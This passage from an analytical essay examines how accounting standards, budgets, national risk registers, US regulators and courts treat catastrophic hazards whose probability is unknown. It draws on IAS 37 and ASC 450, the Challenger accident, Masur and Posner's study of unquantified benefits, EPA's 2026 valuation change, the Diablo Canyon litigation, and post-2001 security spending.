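The two standards also treat ranges differently, and the American one, ASC 450, makes a loss look smaller when people know less about it. Suppose two companies are each certain to lose a lawsuit. The first expects to pay between $40 million and $60 million, the second between $5 million and $95 million, and neither thinks any figure in its range is more likely than another. Under IAS 37, both would record the midpoint, $50 million. Under ASC 450, they would record the minimum, which is $40 million for the first company and $5 million for the second.

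KPMG's *Contingencies, commitments and guarantees* (2025) sets out the American accounting rules as a decision tree whose first question is whether it is "reasonably possible" that the company has incurred a liability. If not, the company records and discloses nothing, however large the loss would be.

The requirement that a liability arise from a past event keeps more potential catastrophe losses out of the accounts than any other requirement. The IASB gives the example of a factory that will need smoke filters in future. The owner records no provision for them, because it could still avoid the cost by changing how the factory operates. For a similar reason, insurers cannot record a liability for hurricane losses that might arise under next year's policies, even though they can estimate the probability with models. A company whose AI system might cause a disaster records no liability for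 it until something has happened.

This strictness is justified because accounts are supposed to show what a company owes today, and managers who could record any loss they imagined could hide profits in good years and release them in bad ones. The standards don't stop companies from spending money on safety, but they can make it look unrewarding. A $5 million safety program lowers this year's profit by $5 million, and the loss it makes less likely would not have appeared in the accounts anyway. Fuller notes to the accounts would at least warn investors, but the US standard-setter dropped a project on disclosing such losses in 2012, according to Deloitte's *History of Guidance on Contingencies*.

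### Paying for disasters afterward

Public budgets mostly cover cash that a government expects to spend soon. The US Congress gives an annual sum to the Disaster Relief Fund, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency runs. After a large disaster, Congress passes *supplemental appropriations*, which are spending laws outside the annual budget. The fund's annual sum for 2005 was about $2 billion. Hurricane Katrina struck in late August that year, and within two weeks Congress had added about $62 billion.

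Regardless of what voters reward, Congress's budget rules make it easier to find money after a disaster than before one. Congress can designate supplemental money as emergency spending, which generally does not count against its annual budget limits. A program to strengthen levees usually has to compete with other spending under those limits.

Past spending also shapes the regular budget. In 2011, Congress created an allowance for disaster relief based on average spending over the previous ten years, leaving out the highest and lowest years. If relief cost $5 billion in nine of those years and $100 billion in the other, the full average would be $14.5 billion, but the formula would give $5 billion. The formula therefore understates the cost of rare disasters. Congress later added a small share of past emergency spending. A hazard that has never occurred adds nothing under either calculation.

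A budget rule can also make legislators account for a loss that is hard to estimate. When Congress considered extending the terrorism insurance backstop in 2007, its rules required a cost estimate. The Congressional Budget Office could not predict attacks, but it calculated an expected cost by weighting outcomes that ranged from no damage to very large losses. The estimate was rough, but it kept legislators from treating the government's promise as free.

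Lord Ricketts, a former British national security adviser, described a similar preference for current problems. He told the committee behind the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) that departments "tend not to invest serious money in what might happen but might not." The committee also cited research estimating that the benefits of reducing disaster risks average about four times the costs. If that is right, governments spend too little on reducing disaster risks in general, including those from floods and storms with long records, so missing probabilities cannot fully explain the underspending.

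### Fiscal risk statements

Some governments publish a *fiscal risk statement*, which describes events that could upset the public finances, such as a bank failure or a large claim on a state guarantee. The International Monetary Fund encourages this, and its *Fiscal Transparency Code* (2014) sets three standards for reporting specific risks. A government meets the basic standard if it discusses its main risks in words, the next if it also estimates their size, and the highest if it also estimates their likelihood "where practicable". The statement can therefore include a liability even if nobody has estimated its likelihood or size.

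The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility, an independent forecaster, often estimates the cost of a scenario without saying how likely it is. In 2022 it calculated that a cyberattack on critical infrastructure could add about 1 percent of national income to government borrowing. That figure is enough to work out how likely an attack would have to be for a cyber defense program to be worth its cost.

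Such a statement need not change any budget. The government judges whether it is meeting its borrowing targets by the Office's central forecast, which does not include the cost of the cyberattack. A minister who pays for the cyber defense program worsens that forecast by its full cost and gets no credit for the lower risk. After COVID-19, the Office concluded that when nobody can foresee the next shock, the most valuable tool may be room to borrow. That is sensible advice for paying for disasters, but room to borrow does not prevent them.

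### Scoring national risks

National risk registers are meant to help governments prepare for risks. The British one is the public version of a classified assessment. The latest edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), appeared in July and contains 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios. The department responsible for each risk describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version once officials have excluded highly unlikely extremes. It then scores the scenario from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and panels of experts review the work.

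According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials consider the next five years for accidents and natural hazards but only two years for attacks, because malicious threats can change faster. The same score therefore implies a higher annual probability for an attack. If the risk is constant from year to year, the scores work out as follows:

| Likelihood score | Chance within the period | Annual chance, accident or natural hazard | Annual chance, attack |
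|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Below 0.04% | Below 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | 0.04% to 0.2% | 0.1% to 0.5% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | 0.2% to 1% | 0.5% to 2.5% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | 1% to 5.6% | 2.5% to 13% |
| 5 | Above 25% | Above 5.6% | Above 13% |

Wide bands make it easier to score a hazard when data are scarce, because officials only have to choose a band. But experts' estimates can still span several bands. If they put the annual probability of an accident anywhere from 0.1 to 2 percent, as in the $10 billion example, it could score 2, 3 or 4. The lowest band also hides large differences. At RAND's estimated rates, a volcanic supereruption is more than 600 times as likely as the impact of a three-kilometer asteroid, yet both would score 1.

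In 2021, a House of Lords committee found that the government's risk assessment was biased against unlikely but severe risks. At the time, officials looked only two years ahead for every risk. Roger Hargreaves, who directed the unit that compiled the assessment, defended the short period, saying that longer ones bring more uncertainty. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee that a two-year outlook gives "the wrong answer". The committee also warned that estimates of likelihood could be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, especially for attacks, so plotting them on a chart could create false confidence. It asked the government to assess risks over five years, and to assess the most serious and least likely ones over 15 years as well.

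The Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) agreed with the spirit of the criticism. The five-year period for accidents and natural hazards meets one of the committee's requests, but it makes less difference to very rare events. A hazard with a 0.03 percent annual probability has a 0.06 percent chance of occurring in two years and a 0.15 percent chance in five, and it scores 1 in both cases.

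COVID-19 exposed a different flaw. In the 2017 register, officials estimated that an emerging infectious disease might kill up to 100 people in the UK. By the time of a House of Lords (2023) debate on the committee's findings, the pandemic had killed some 211,000. In the same register, officials had ranked pandemic influenza among the gravest risks and allowed for as many as 750,000 deaths, but they listed new diseases separately and planned mainly for flu. The register would have been less misleading if they had admitted in it that they had no idea how many people a new coronavirus might kill.

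### Where AI appears

The British risk register first included AI in 2023, according to Tech Monitor, but as a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-term problem that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. The Cabinet Office left chronic risks out of the scored list to keep the register useful to emergency planners, and promised a separate process for them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, responded that this process should include extreme risks and look 15 to 25 years ahead.

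The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 risks. It says that probabilistic methods work less well for systemic and enduring risks, so it relies on scenarios and expert workshops. The chapter on AI covers bias, fraud, job losses, cyberattacks and a possible arms race. It gives no likelihood score and does not discuss people losing control of an AI system.

In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. In his written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister (Jarvis, 2026) did not commit to this, but said that the science and technology department has its own AI risk register, which does include them. The 2026 edition still classes AI as a chronic risk. AI has no score of its own, but it can raise the score for a cyberattack, because departments must show how chronic risks affect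 the emergencies they score.

Some effects of AI, such as job losses, may well be gradual, but a loss of control could be abrupt. It would then fit the government's definition of an acute risk, a discrete event that requires an emergency response. Lack of data does not fully explain why the register leaves it unscored either. The register gives "disease X", a pandemic from a still unidentified pathogen, a 5 to 25 percent chance within five years. Officials can defend that figure by pointing to past pandemics. They have no past AI catastrophes to count, but rough scoring is still possible. *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (The Strategist, 2025) describes a study in which 64 experts used the British method to assess five AI threats to Australia and found current safeguards inadequate.

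### Managers and the space shuttle

Procedures only partly explain how institutions treat these losses, because managers do not always use the probabilities they have. In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987), James March and Zur Shapira drew on interviews with American and Israeli executives and on earlier surveys of managers. Most of the executives thought of risk mainly as the amount they could lose, and paid little attention to precise probabilities. March and Shapira also concluded that managers tend to ignore very unlikely outcomes, however serious.

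If these managers are typical, whether people think about a hazard depends less on having a probability for it than on believing it could really happen. Once they believe that, the size of the loss can hold their attention even without an estimate, though they may stop thinking about the hazard if someone calls it remote. The evidence is limited because it is largely executives' accounts of themselves, but it fits the insurance experiments in which people either dismissed a rare loss or paid far too much to avoid it.

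NASA managers had an estimate of the chance of losing a space shuttle, but it was far too low. After *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the risk in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report. Working engineers put it at around 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

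Estimates of the main engines' failure rate were just as far apart. NASA management claimed 1 in 100,000. Engineers at the manufacturer estimated 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers 1 in 300, and an independent consultant 1 or 2 in 100.

A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew. They said the chance of success for crewed flights was "necessarily very close to 1.0", and they preferred "engineering judgment" to numerical probabilities. Feynman asked why, in that case, their figure differed so much from the engineers' judgment.

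Managers also took the shuttle's 24 earlier successes as evidence of safety, but that record gave little reason to prefer their estimate to the engineers'. Even if the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of 24 successes in a row would have been 79 percent. On some of those flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets, the part that later failed on *Challenger*. Officials noted that one seal had eroded by only a third of the depth needed to make it fail, and called this a "safety factor of three". Feynman replied that the designers had not expected the seals to erode at all, so any erosion was a warning.

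Suppose that losing a shuttle cost $3 billion, leaving aside the lives of the crew, and that a repair costing $1 million per flight would halve the risk. If the risk is 1 in 100, the repair saves an average of $15 million per flight. If it is 1 in 100,000, the repair saves only $15,000 and seems a waste of money. An analyst with no estimate could have worked out that the repair pays for itself if the risk is above 1 in 1,500, and the record of past rocket failures would have shown that it was. The false estimate of 1 in 100,000 was worse than having no estimate because it removed any reason to check whether the repair was worthwhile.

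*Shuttle Risk Progression* describes how NASA analysts later used 30 years of flights to reconstruct the early risk. According to the news site collectSPACE, NASA's safety office put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen, which ended with the *Challenger* accident. At those rates, the chance of 24 successes before the accident was only about 7 percent, so either NASA was very lucky or the reconstruction somewhat overstates the risk. Even the engineers had probably underestimated the risk. Safie and Fuller report that NASA has used quantitative risk assessment extensively since the accident.

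### Registers and reserves that brought in money

Written procedures can also help institutions act on a hazard that has no agreed probability, such as severe space weather, in which eruptions on the sun disrupt power grids and satellites. The strongest storm on record struck in 1859, before there was much electrical equipment to damage. Published estimates of the chance of a similar storm within a decade have ranged from under 1 percent to about 12 percent. The UK added the hazard to its public register in 2012. Two years later its weather service opened a 24-hour forecasting center, and a £20 million research program followed. The register may not have caused all of this, since scientists had also been lobbying, but listing the hazard made a department formally responsible for it, when previously none clearly had been.

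The entry for disease X could have a similar effect. Before COVID-19, the worst case for a pandemic assumed influenza, and planners preparing for it had little reason to buy equipment suited to other diseases. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) reports that planning now covers all five routes by which a disease can spread. The government has also held its largest pandemic exercise. Protective equipment is useful against many pathogens, so officials can justify a stockpile without knowing the probability of any one of them.

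An institution can create a reserve for a loss without estimating its probability. In 2004, Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for Project BioShield, a program to buy medicines and vaccines against biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological attacks. Before officials could buy a countermeasure, the Secretary of Homeland Security had to determine that the agent it treats posed a "material threat" to the country. Nobody had to estimate how likely an attack was. This made the spending possible, but it also left officials unable to tell whether $5.6 billion was too much.

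For years, Mexican law instead reserved at least 0.4 percent of annual federal spending for disasters, regardless of what anyone expected to happen. Most of the money went to rebuilding and little to prevention, so the rule guaranteed money for disasters without making them less likely. The government began to dissolve the disaster fund in 2020, alleging waste and corruption in public trusts.

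## How regulators and courts treat benefits and hazards without numbers

Governments can also act on a hazard by making other people pay for precautions. A US agency that wants to do this usually has to estimate its rule's costs and benefits. President Reagan imposed this duty in 1981, and later presidents kept it with changes. It applies most strictly to major rules, broadly those with an economic effect of at least $100 million a year. The agency states the costs and benefits in dollars as far as it can and sends the analysis to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) for review.

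When an agency subtracts costs from benefits, a benefit it cannot quantify can end up counted as zero. Suppose a rule would cost $100 million a year, prevent illnesses worth $70 million and also make an industrial disaster less likely. If nobody can say how much less likely, the agency describes the disaster in words and reports a net loss of $30 million, the same total it would report if reducing that risk had no value. Officials may still issue the rule, because OMB tells them to use judgment about effects they cannot quantify. Leaving the benefit out of the total leads to neglect only if officials or judges rely on the total alone.

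### Unknown probabilities, effects and values

Masur and Posner (2016), in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty*, examined all 106 major rules that they found US agencies had issued from 2010 to 2013. Their examples show that agencies leave benefits blank for quite different reasons:

| Missing figure | Rule | What the agency could not estimate | What it did know |
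|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Limits on living organisms in ships' ballast water | How likely the organisms are to invade US waters | Compliance would cost $92 million a year |
| Effect of the rule | Safety measures for deepwater oil drilling | How much the measures would reduce the chance of a blowout | There had been one catastrophic spill in 4,123 deepwater wells |
| Money value | Wider legal protection for disabled workers | What dignity and freedom from stigma are worth | Accommodating a worker costs $150 on average |

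The drilling agency had a crude probability that did not account for how long each well had operated. BP's 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico had cost the company about $42 billion by early 2013. If one such spill occurs per 4,123 wells, the expected loss is about $10 million per well, so a measure that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth about $1 million per well. The agency did not estimate the damage from a spill or how much of the risk its measures would remove.

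No forecast could have supplied the figure missing from the disability rule. Of these three rules, only the one on ballast water addressed a hazard whose probability nobody could estimate. Statistics on "unquantified benefits" are therefore weak evidence about unknown probabilities. Agencies blamed missing data or inadequate models in 77 of the 106 rules, and said in nine that something was impossible to quantify in principle. But the 77 include rules whose effects were unknown as well as rules on hazards whose probabilities were unknown.

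### How often the figures are missing

Only two of the 106 analyses put a dollar figure on every cost and benefit:

| Dollar figures in the analysis | Rules |
|---|---|
| Complete for both costs and benefits | 2 |
| Partial for both | 48 |
| None for benefits | 36 |
| None for costs | 9 |
| None for either | 11 |

The last three rows add up to 56 rules, more than half the total. Benefits are missing more often than costs because companies can look up the price of a filter, but there is no market price for preventing an invasion of foreign mussels. Companies that oppose a rule also have good reason to tell the agency what it would cost them.

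Agencies issued all 36 rules that had a cost figure but no benefit figure, so they do not always treat an unquantified benefit as zero. But most of those rules were cheap or required by statute. They cost $150 million each on average, compared with about $750 million for rules with partial figures for both costs and benefits. Agencies may find it harder to justify a very expensive rule without a benefit figure.

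These counts also exclude rules that agencies dropped because they had no benefit figure. Victor Gilinsky, a former member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told Masur and Posner that the commission was once thought to "stack the deck" against regulation by refusing to quantify any benefit except effects on human health. Masur and Posner could not verify this.

*The Problem of Unquantified Benefits* (Sinden, 2019) studied 45 analyses that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote for major rules between 2002 and 2015. EPA has the best reputation of any agency for this kind of work, but in 80 percent of the analyses it lacked the data to quantify some type of benefit that it had described as important, significant or substantial, or potentially so.

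More recent rules appear to omit less, but the counts are less strict. According to OMB's *Report to Congress on the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulations* (2025), 30 major rules from fiscal year 2023 had a dollar figure for costs, benefits or both. Ten of these had no figure for benefits and one had none for costs, so 36.7 percent were missing one or the other. In the previous three years, 61 of 92 rules (66.3 percent) were missing one or the other, according to OMB (2024). Both reports count a partial figure as an estimate, so they would miss most of the omissions that Sinden found.

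### Zero or a stated guess

The economist Robert Hahn deliberately counted missing benefit estimates as zero when he compared the costs and benefits of 136 rules. This gave dozens of the rules a total benefit of zero, including rules that required double hulls on oil tankers and protected farm workers from toxic pesticides. The law professor Richard Parker objected that these rules must have done some good. One of his examples was a 1995 rule on burning municipal waste. EPA had put a value on cutting three pollutants but not on cutting dioxin, cadmium, mercury or lead, which it knew were dangerous.

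Hahn argues for counting unquantified benefits as zero because this encourages agencies to produce better figures, any other number would be arbitrary, and officials can still consider those benefits separately when they decide. Masur and Posner reply that the incentive is pointless if the data are impossible or too expensive to get. They also consider zero more arbitrary than an expert's guess, and note that Hahn cannot call a rule a mistake if he lets officials justify it by benefits outside the total.

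Hahn's incentive argument is strongest for cases like deepwater drilling, where the agency could have estimated more than it did, and weakest for a hazard that has never occurred, because there are no records to collect. Parker thought EPA was partly to blame because it had described at length how poisonous the metals were without saying whether current emissions posed a significant risk or how much of that risk came from waste burners.

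Masur and Posner would require agencies to publish a guess and revise it later. They imagine a chemical that causes cancer in rats at huge doses but whose effect on people nobody has studied. Masks for the 100 exposed workers would cost $1 million. An experienced safety official guesses that each worker has a 1 percent chance of dying of cancer from the chemical, so the masks would prevent one expected death. If preventing a death is worth $6 million, the masks are worth that much plus $10,000 for avoided headaches. They would be worth their cost if each worker's chance of death were above about 1 in 600, so the official could overestimate the danger almost sixfold and still be right to require them.

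Under this proposal, an agency would have to say when and how it would check each guess against new evidence. OMB's reviewers would give less weight to agencies whose guesses often needed revision, and would step in if two agencies valued the same harm differently. Masur and Posner accept that a biased official could pick a convenient number, but think bias is easier to catch in a published figure than in a vague judgment.

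This should work well for headaches or school lunches, where evidence builds up quickly. It would work less well for rare catastrophes. Suppose one official guesses that a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and another guesses 0.1 percent. Five years without a disaster are 95 percent likely if the first official is right and 99.5 percent likely if the second is, so a review after five such years would give little evidence about which guess was better. Publishing the guesses would still let outsiders see whether two agencies had assumed very different odds for the same hazard.

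### Break-even analysis of a border rule

When numbers are missing, OMB recommends break-even analysis, which works out how large a rule's benefits must be to justify its cost. Sunstein, who also favors this method, gives the example of a clean-water rule that costs $200 million. If the rule protects 20 small lakes that few people use, the benefit would have to be worth $10 million per lake, which seems implausible, but $1,000 per lake is enough if it protects 200,000 busy lakes.

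Homeland security rules suit the method because nobody can count the attacks that a rule prevents. In the late 2000s, the government began to require travelers arriving by land from Canada and Mexico to show a passport or a similarly secure document, a policy called the Western Hemisphere Travel Initiative. Henry Willis and Tom LaTourrette of RAND calculated how much the rule would have to reduce terrorism losses to cover its cost. They used a commercial model to estimate average losses of $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, depending on the value given to deaths and injuries. The rule cost roughly $350 million a year, so it would have to reduce those losses by 7 to 13 percent. If actual losses were half the model's estimate, the required reduction would be 14 to 26 percent.

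These figures don't show whether the rule was worthwhile. Checking documents at land borders might stop some attackers, but others could fly in or already live in the country. The calculation also relies on a modeled rate of attacks, which is a matter of judgment. An analyst could avoid the model by saying that the rule must prevent one $35 billion attack per century to be worthwhile, but someone would still have to decide whether that is plausible.

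For this reason, Masur and Posner call the calculation idle. They argue that any official who acts on it must have a best estimate in mind and should publish it. That is too harsh, since officials with different estimates may still agree on whether a rule breaks even. Their objection is stronger for cases like the border rule, where the required reduction is neither obviously easy nor obviously impossible. The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) praises a 2015 food safety rule for which the Food and Drug Administration used break-even analysis, because outbreaks and deliberate contamination are too sporadic to predict.

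### Mercury and carbon in court

Judges can treat a missing figure as a legal problem. In 2012, EPA limited mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants, at a cost of $9.6 billion a year. The only benefit of the mercury cuts that it valued in dollars was less harm to the intelligence of children whose mothers ate freshwater fish caught for recreation. EPA estimated that some 239,000 children a year would each gain about one five-hundredth of an IQ point, worth about $5 million in total. It described harm to memory, hearts, immune systems and wildlife without giving dollar figures.

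In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that EPA should have considered cost before deciding to regulate. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that it was not rational to impose billions of dollars in costs for "a few dollars" in benefits. The regulation would also reduce fine particles, a benefit worth $37 billion to $90 billion a year, but EPA had conceded that this benefit was irrelevant to its initial decision.

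Masur and Posner's own example suggests that a fuller count of the mercury benefits would not have saved the rule in court, although they think it might have. If mercury gave each exposed adult a 1 in 50,000 chance of a fatal heart attack, the rule would prevent about seven deaths a year, worth about $50 million. That is ten times the benefit EPA counted but only about half a percent of the rule's cost. The reduction in particles, which EPA had left out of its legal argument, mattered far more than the mercury effects it had not quantified.

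Judges have also objected when an agency leaves out a benefit because its value is uncertain. In 2008, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reviewed fuel-economy standards for light trucks. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had assigned no value to lower carbon dioxide emissions because published estimates of the damage varied so much. The court said the value was "certainly not zero" and ruled the omission arbitrary. Two years later, a group of federal agencies published shared estimates of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide.

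That reasoning requires only that the credible range exclude zero. It fits many hazards whose probability is disputed, because experts can differ a hundredfold and still agree that the probability is above zero. Another appeals court applied a similar standard to costs when the Securities and Exchange Commission said it could not reliably estimate the cost of a rule for mutual funds. According to The Regulatory Review, the judges told the commission to choose the most plausible estimate and "hazard a guess". But Masur and Posner say courts rarely strike down a rule because it lacks a benefit figure.

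### EPA removes a number it had

In January 2026, EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. Those benefits had made up most of the monetized benefits of many air rules. The change came with new standards for gas-fired turbines. E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* reports that EPA had estimated health benefits of up to $670 million for its stricter 2024 proposal. The final rule had no such estimate.

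EPA (2026) said that its past figures had given the public "a false sense of precision". It had often valued each ton of pollution at a national average benefit, although the harm depends on local weather, chemistry and population. It also said that the health effects of small amounts of pollution had become harder to estimate as the air got cleaner. EPA said it would keep counting tons of emissions and return to dollar values when it was confident enough in its models.

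These are reasonable grounds for publishing a wide range, but EPA did not apply the same standard to costs. It lacked the data to price the controls it expected smaller turbines to use, so it used the price of a more expensive technology and warned that the resulting estimate was probably too high. It reported that the rule would save industry a net $34 million to $87 million at a 3 percent discount rate. These savings include fuel saved over each turbine's 30-year life, but the emissions estimates stop in 2032. Over that shorter period, according to EPA's figures, emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help form both pollutants, could fall by as much as 765 tons or rise by as much as 220 tons.

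Critics dispute that EPA ever hid the uncertainty. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* says that EPA had published ranges and confidence limits for decades, and that outside scientific panels had repeatedly reviewed its methods. For the 2024 turbine proposal, EPA based its estimate of the risk of early death on two large studies, one of which covered 68.5 million older Americans. Issues in Science and Technology's *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations* explains that EPA reported a low and a high result because the studies gave different answers.

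The Texas Public Policy Foundation, an advocacy group that supports the change, calls the link between today's low pollution levels and poor health "extremely tenuous". An EPA spokesperson told Axios that not putting a dollar value on a health effect doesn't mean ignoring it (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026). Jeffrey Holmstead, who ran EPA's air office under President George W. Bush, agrees that the law leaves the method to the agency. But he said that any sophisticated analysis has to attempt a dollar figure for the benefits as well as for the costs (Borunda, *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits*, 2026).

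EPA soon left health benefits out of its analyses of other rules. When it proposed looser controls on plants that sterilize products with ethylene oxide, a carcinogen, it estimated industry's savings but not the harm from the extra exposure. It also did not estimate the lost health benefits when it finalized a rule on municipal waste incinerators that was weaker than its 2024 proposal. Parker and Hahn had also disagreed about waste incinerators, but EPA now had three more decades of research.

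An article in the New York Law Journal (2026) calls the government-wide disregard of benefits a bad-faith effort to help favored industries. Outsiders can't prove the motive, but a lack of numbers doesn't explain EPA's decision, because the agency already had estimates with published ranges. Other policies had also shifted attention toward costs. According to the Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, a January 2025 order requires agencies to repeal ten rules for each new one and to offset the new rule's costs. The saving from a repeal counts toward that offset whether or not anyone has estimated the harm the repeal would do.

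### Terrorism at Diablo Canyon

A dispute involving the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was the clearest test of whether an agency may ignore a hazard because its probability cannot be estimated. It arose under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them but does not require them to choose the safest option.

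In December 2001, the electricity company PG&E applied to store used nuclear fuel in casks at its Diablo Canyon plant on the California coast. A local group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, and the Sierra Club asked the NRC to study what would happen if terrorists attacked the site. The commission refused, for four reasons:

- An attack was too remote from the decision to license the casks.
- Nobody could determine the risk of an attack, so studying it would be meaningless.
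- The law did not require agencies to analyze the worst case.
- A public review was the wrong place to discuss security secrets.

The Ninth Circuit rejected all four of the NRC's arguments in June 2006. It said that the NRC could study how terrorists might attack, which weapons they might use and how much radiation might escape without estimating the probability of an attack. The court reasoned that an effect can matter even if nobody can quantify it, and noted that the commission's own rules told staff to describe such effects in words. The judges also found the NRC inconsistent. After September 2001, it had conducted a top-to-bottom review of security at nuclear plants and ordered improvements, which showed that it did not consider the threat too speculative to act on.

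The NRC left terrorism out of the environmental study, but it required plants to spend money on guards and barriers. Someone who read only the study would have wrongly concluded that the agency was neglecting the hazard.

The ruling also had little effect on the casks. After the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2007, NRC staff studied plausible attacks, kept some details secret and concluded that the project would have no significant environmental impact. The license stood, and the Ninth Circuit accepted the new study in 2011. The court had required the NRC to consider the hazard, which the agency could do without estimating a probability, but had not specified how much protection the agency should require.

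In 2009, the Third Circuit reached the opposite result. New Jersey wanted the NRC to study an aircraft attack before renewing the license of the Oyster Creek reactor. The judges said that the causal link between renewing a license and an attack was too remote, since terrorists would have to act in between and the NRC does not control the airspace. They added that the NRC had already studied severe accidents and found that an attack would be no worse, and that New Jersey had not shown otherwise.

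The Third Circuit sided with the NRC because of causation, not because the probability was unknown. Because the two circuits disagreed, the commission then considered terrorism in its environmental reviews in the Ninth Circuit's territory but not elsewhere. Its reviews could therefore cover an attack on casks in California and omit one on identical casks in New Jersey, although nobody knew the probability of an attack in either state.

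The Energy Department lost a similar case in the Ninth Circuit in October 2006, over a laboratory for dangerous microbes at Livermore, California. That December, it told staff throughout the country to consider sabotage and terrorism in every environmental study. They could often start from the accidents they already analyzed, because a release of germs or radiation does much the same damage whether or not somebody intended it. The department's revised study of the Livermore laboratory again found no significant impact, and the laboratory opened in 2008.

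### The worst-case rule and its repeal

The NRC's remark about worst cases referred to a regulation that the government had already abandoned. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office that oversaw environmental reviews, issued the regulation in 1978. It applied to agencies that lacked important information and could not get it at a reasonable price. If they wanted to go ahead anyway, they had to describe the worst that might happen and indicate how probable it was.

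Courts applied the worst-case rule literally. In 1983, one appeals court made the Army Corps of Engineers consider what would happen if a supertanker lost its whole cargo of oil in Galveston Bay, Texas. Another required a worst-case analysis of the possibility that a herbicide sprayed on public land causes cancer. The rule kept agencies from assuming that an unknown risk was no risk, but it set no clear limit on the analysis, since someone can nearly always imagine a worse accident.

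The council repealed the requirement in 1986, saying it could breed "endless hypothesis and speculation". Under the replacement, agencies had to admit what they did not know and summarize the credible evidence. They also had to consider unlikely catastrophes if the analysis had credible scientific support and did not rest on pure conjecture. The Supreme Court accepted the change in 1989.

The 1986 version was the better rule for most hazards. It required evidence that a catastrophe could happen, but not a precise probability. Oil spills and reactor accidents easily meet that requirement, but a hazard that has never occurred may not, because experts may dispute the evidence that it could happen as well as its probability.

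That rule is now gone too. In 2025, President Trump revoked the order on which the council had based its regulations, and the council withdrew them all that April. Agencies now follow their own procedures and the act, which Congress amended in 2023 to cover "reasonably foreseeable" effects. Congress did not specify whether these include unlikely catastrophes.

Courts have also become less willing to intervene. In May 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the approval of an 88-mile railway in Utah that would carry crude oil, even though the agency that approved it had not fully studied the effects of the extra drilling and refining. The Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies about which effects to study and in how much detail. It did not overturn the Diablo Canyon decision, but the same case would probably be harder to win today. An agency can still choose to study an attack or accident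 of unknown probability, as the Energy Department did, but no government-wide regulation now requires it to.

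## When institutions spend heavily without a probability

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission made power plants pay for guards and barriers against attacks, even though it said nobody could determine how likely those attacks were. After September 2001, the rest of the US government did much the same on a far larger scale.

### Counterterrorism after 2001

*Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (Mueller and Stewart, 2011) reports that by 2009 US governments were spending about $75 billion a year more on domestic security than in 2001, after inflation. Federal homeland security programs accounted for $50 billion of the increase, intelligence for $15 billion, and states and cities for $10 billion. Over the decade, the extra cost exceeded $1 trillion, including private spending and indirect costs such as airport delays but excluding the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

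Officials rarely said how likely an attack was. In Department of Homeland Security documents, Mueller and Stewart found only one numerical estimate of how much a measure reduced risk, and no likelihood more exact than words such as "high" or "imminent". The department often gave a site up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, then added up to 20 for the likelihood of one. A site with 75 points for vulnerability and consequences but no chance of attack would therefore outrank a site with 50 that terrorists were certain to attack.

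Mueller and Stewart did the break-even calculation that the department had not. They assumed that older security measures and a more watchful public had already removed half the risk, and that the new spending removed a further 45 percentage points. They meant this to be generous, since the cheapest and most effective measures usually come first. A year's extra spending then pays for itself if

number of attacks × loss per attack × 0.45 = $75 billion

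where the attacks are those that would succeed without the security measures.

| Type of attack | Loss per attack | Attacks that would otherwise succeed | Attacks the new spending stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car bomb like the failed one in Times Square in 2010 | $100 million | 1,667 a year | 750 a year |
| London bombings of 2005 | $5 billion | 33 a year | 15 a year |
| September 11 | $200 billion | 5 every 6 years | 3 every 8 years |
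| Nuclear bomb in central New York | $5 trillion | 1 every 30 years | 1 every 67 years |

The paper's best-known figure is 1,667, but the last column shows how many attacks the money has to prevent. Even 750 car bombs a year means preventing about two a day.

Each row of the table treats a single kind of attack as the only threat, but the same police and intelligence officers work against all of them. Suppose that without the measures, the country would suffer ten car bombs a year, a London-style attack every two years, another September 11 every 20 years and a nuclear attack every 200 years. The expected loss would be $38.5 billion a year. Measures that removed 45 percent of it would save about $17 billion a year, less than a quarter of their cost. Nearly two-thirds of that saving comes from the nuclear attack, and if such an attack would otherwise happen once every 33 years, the program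 would break even.

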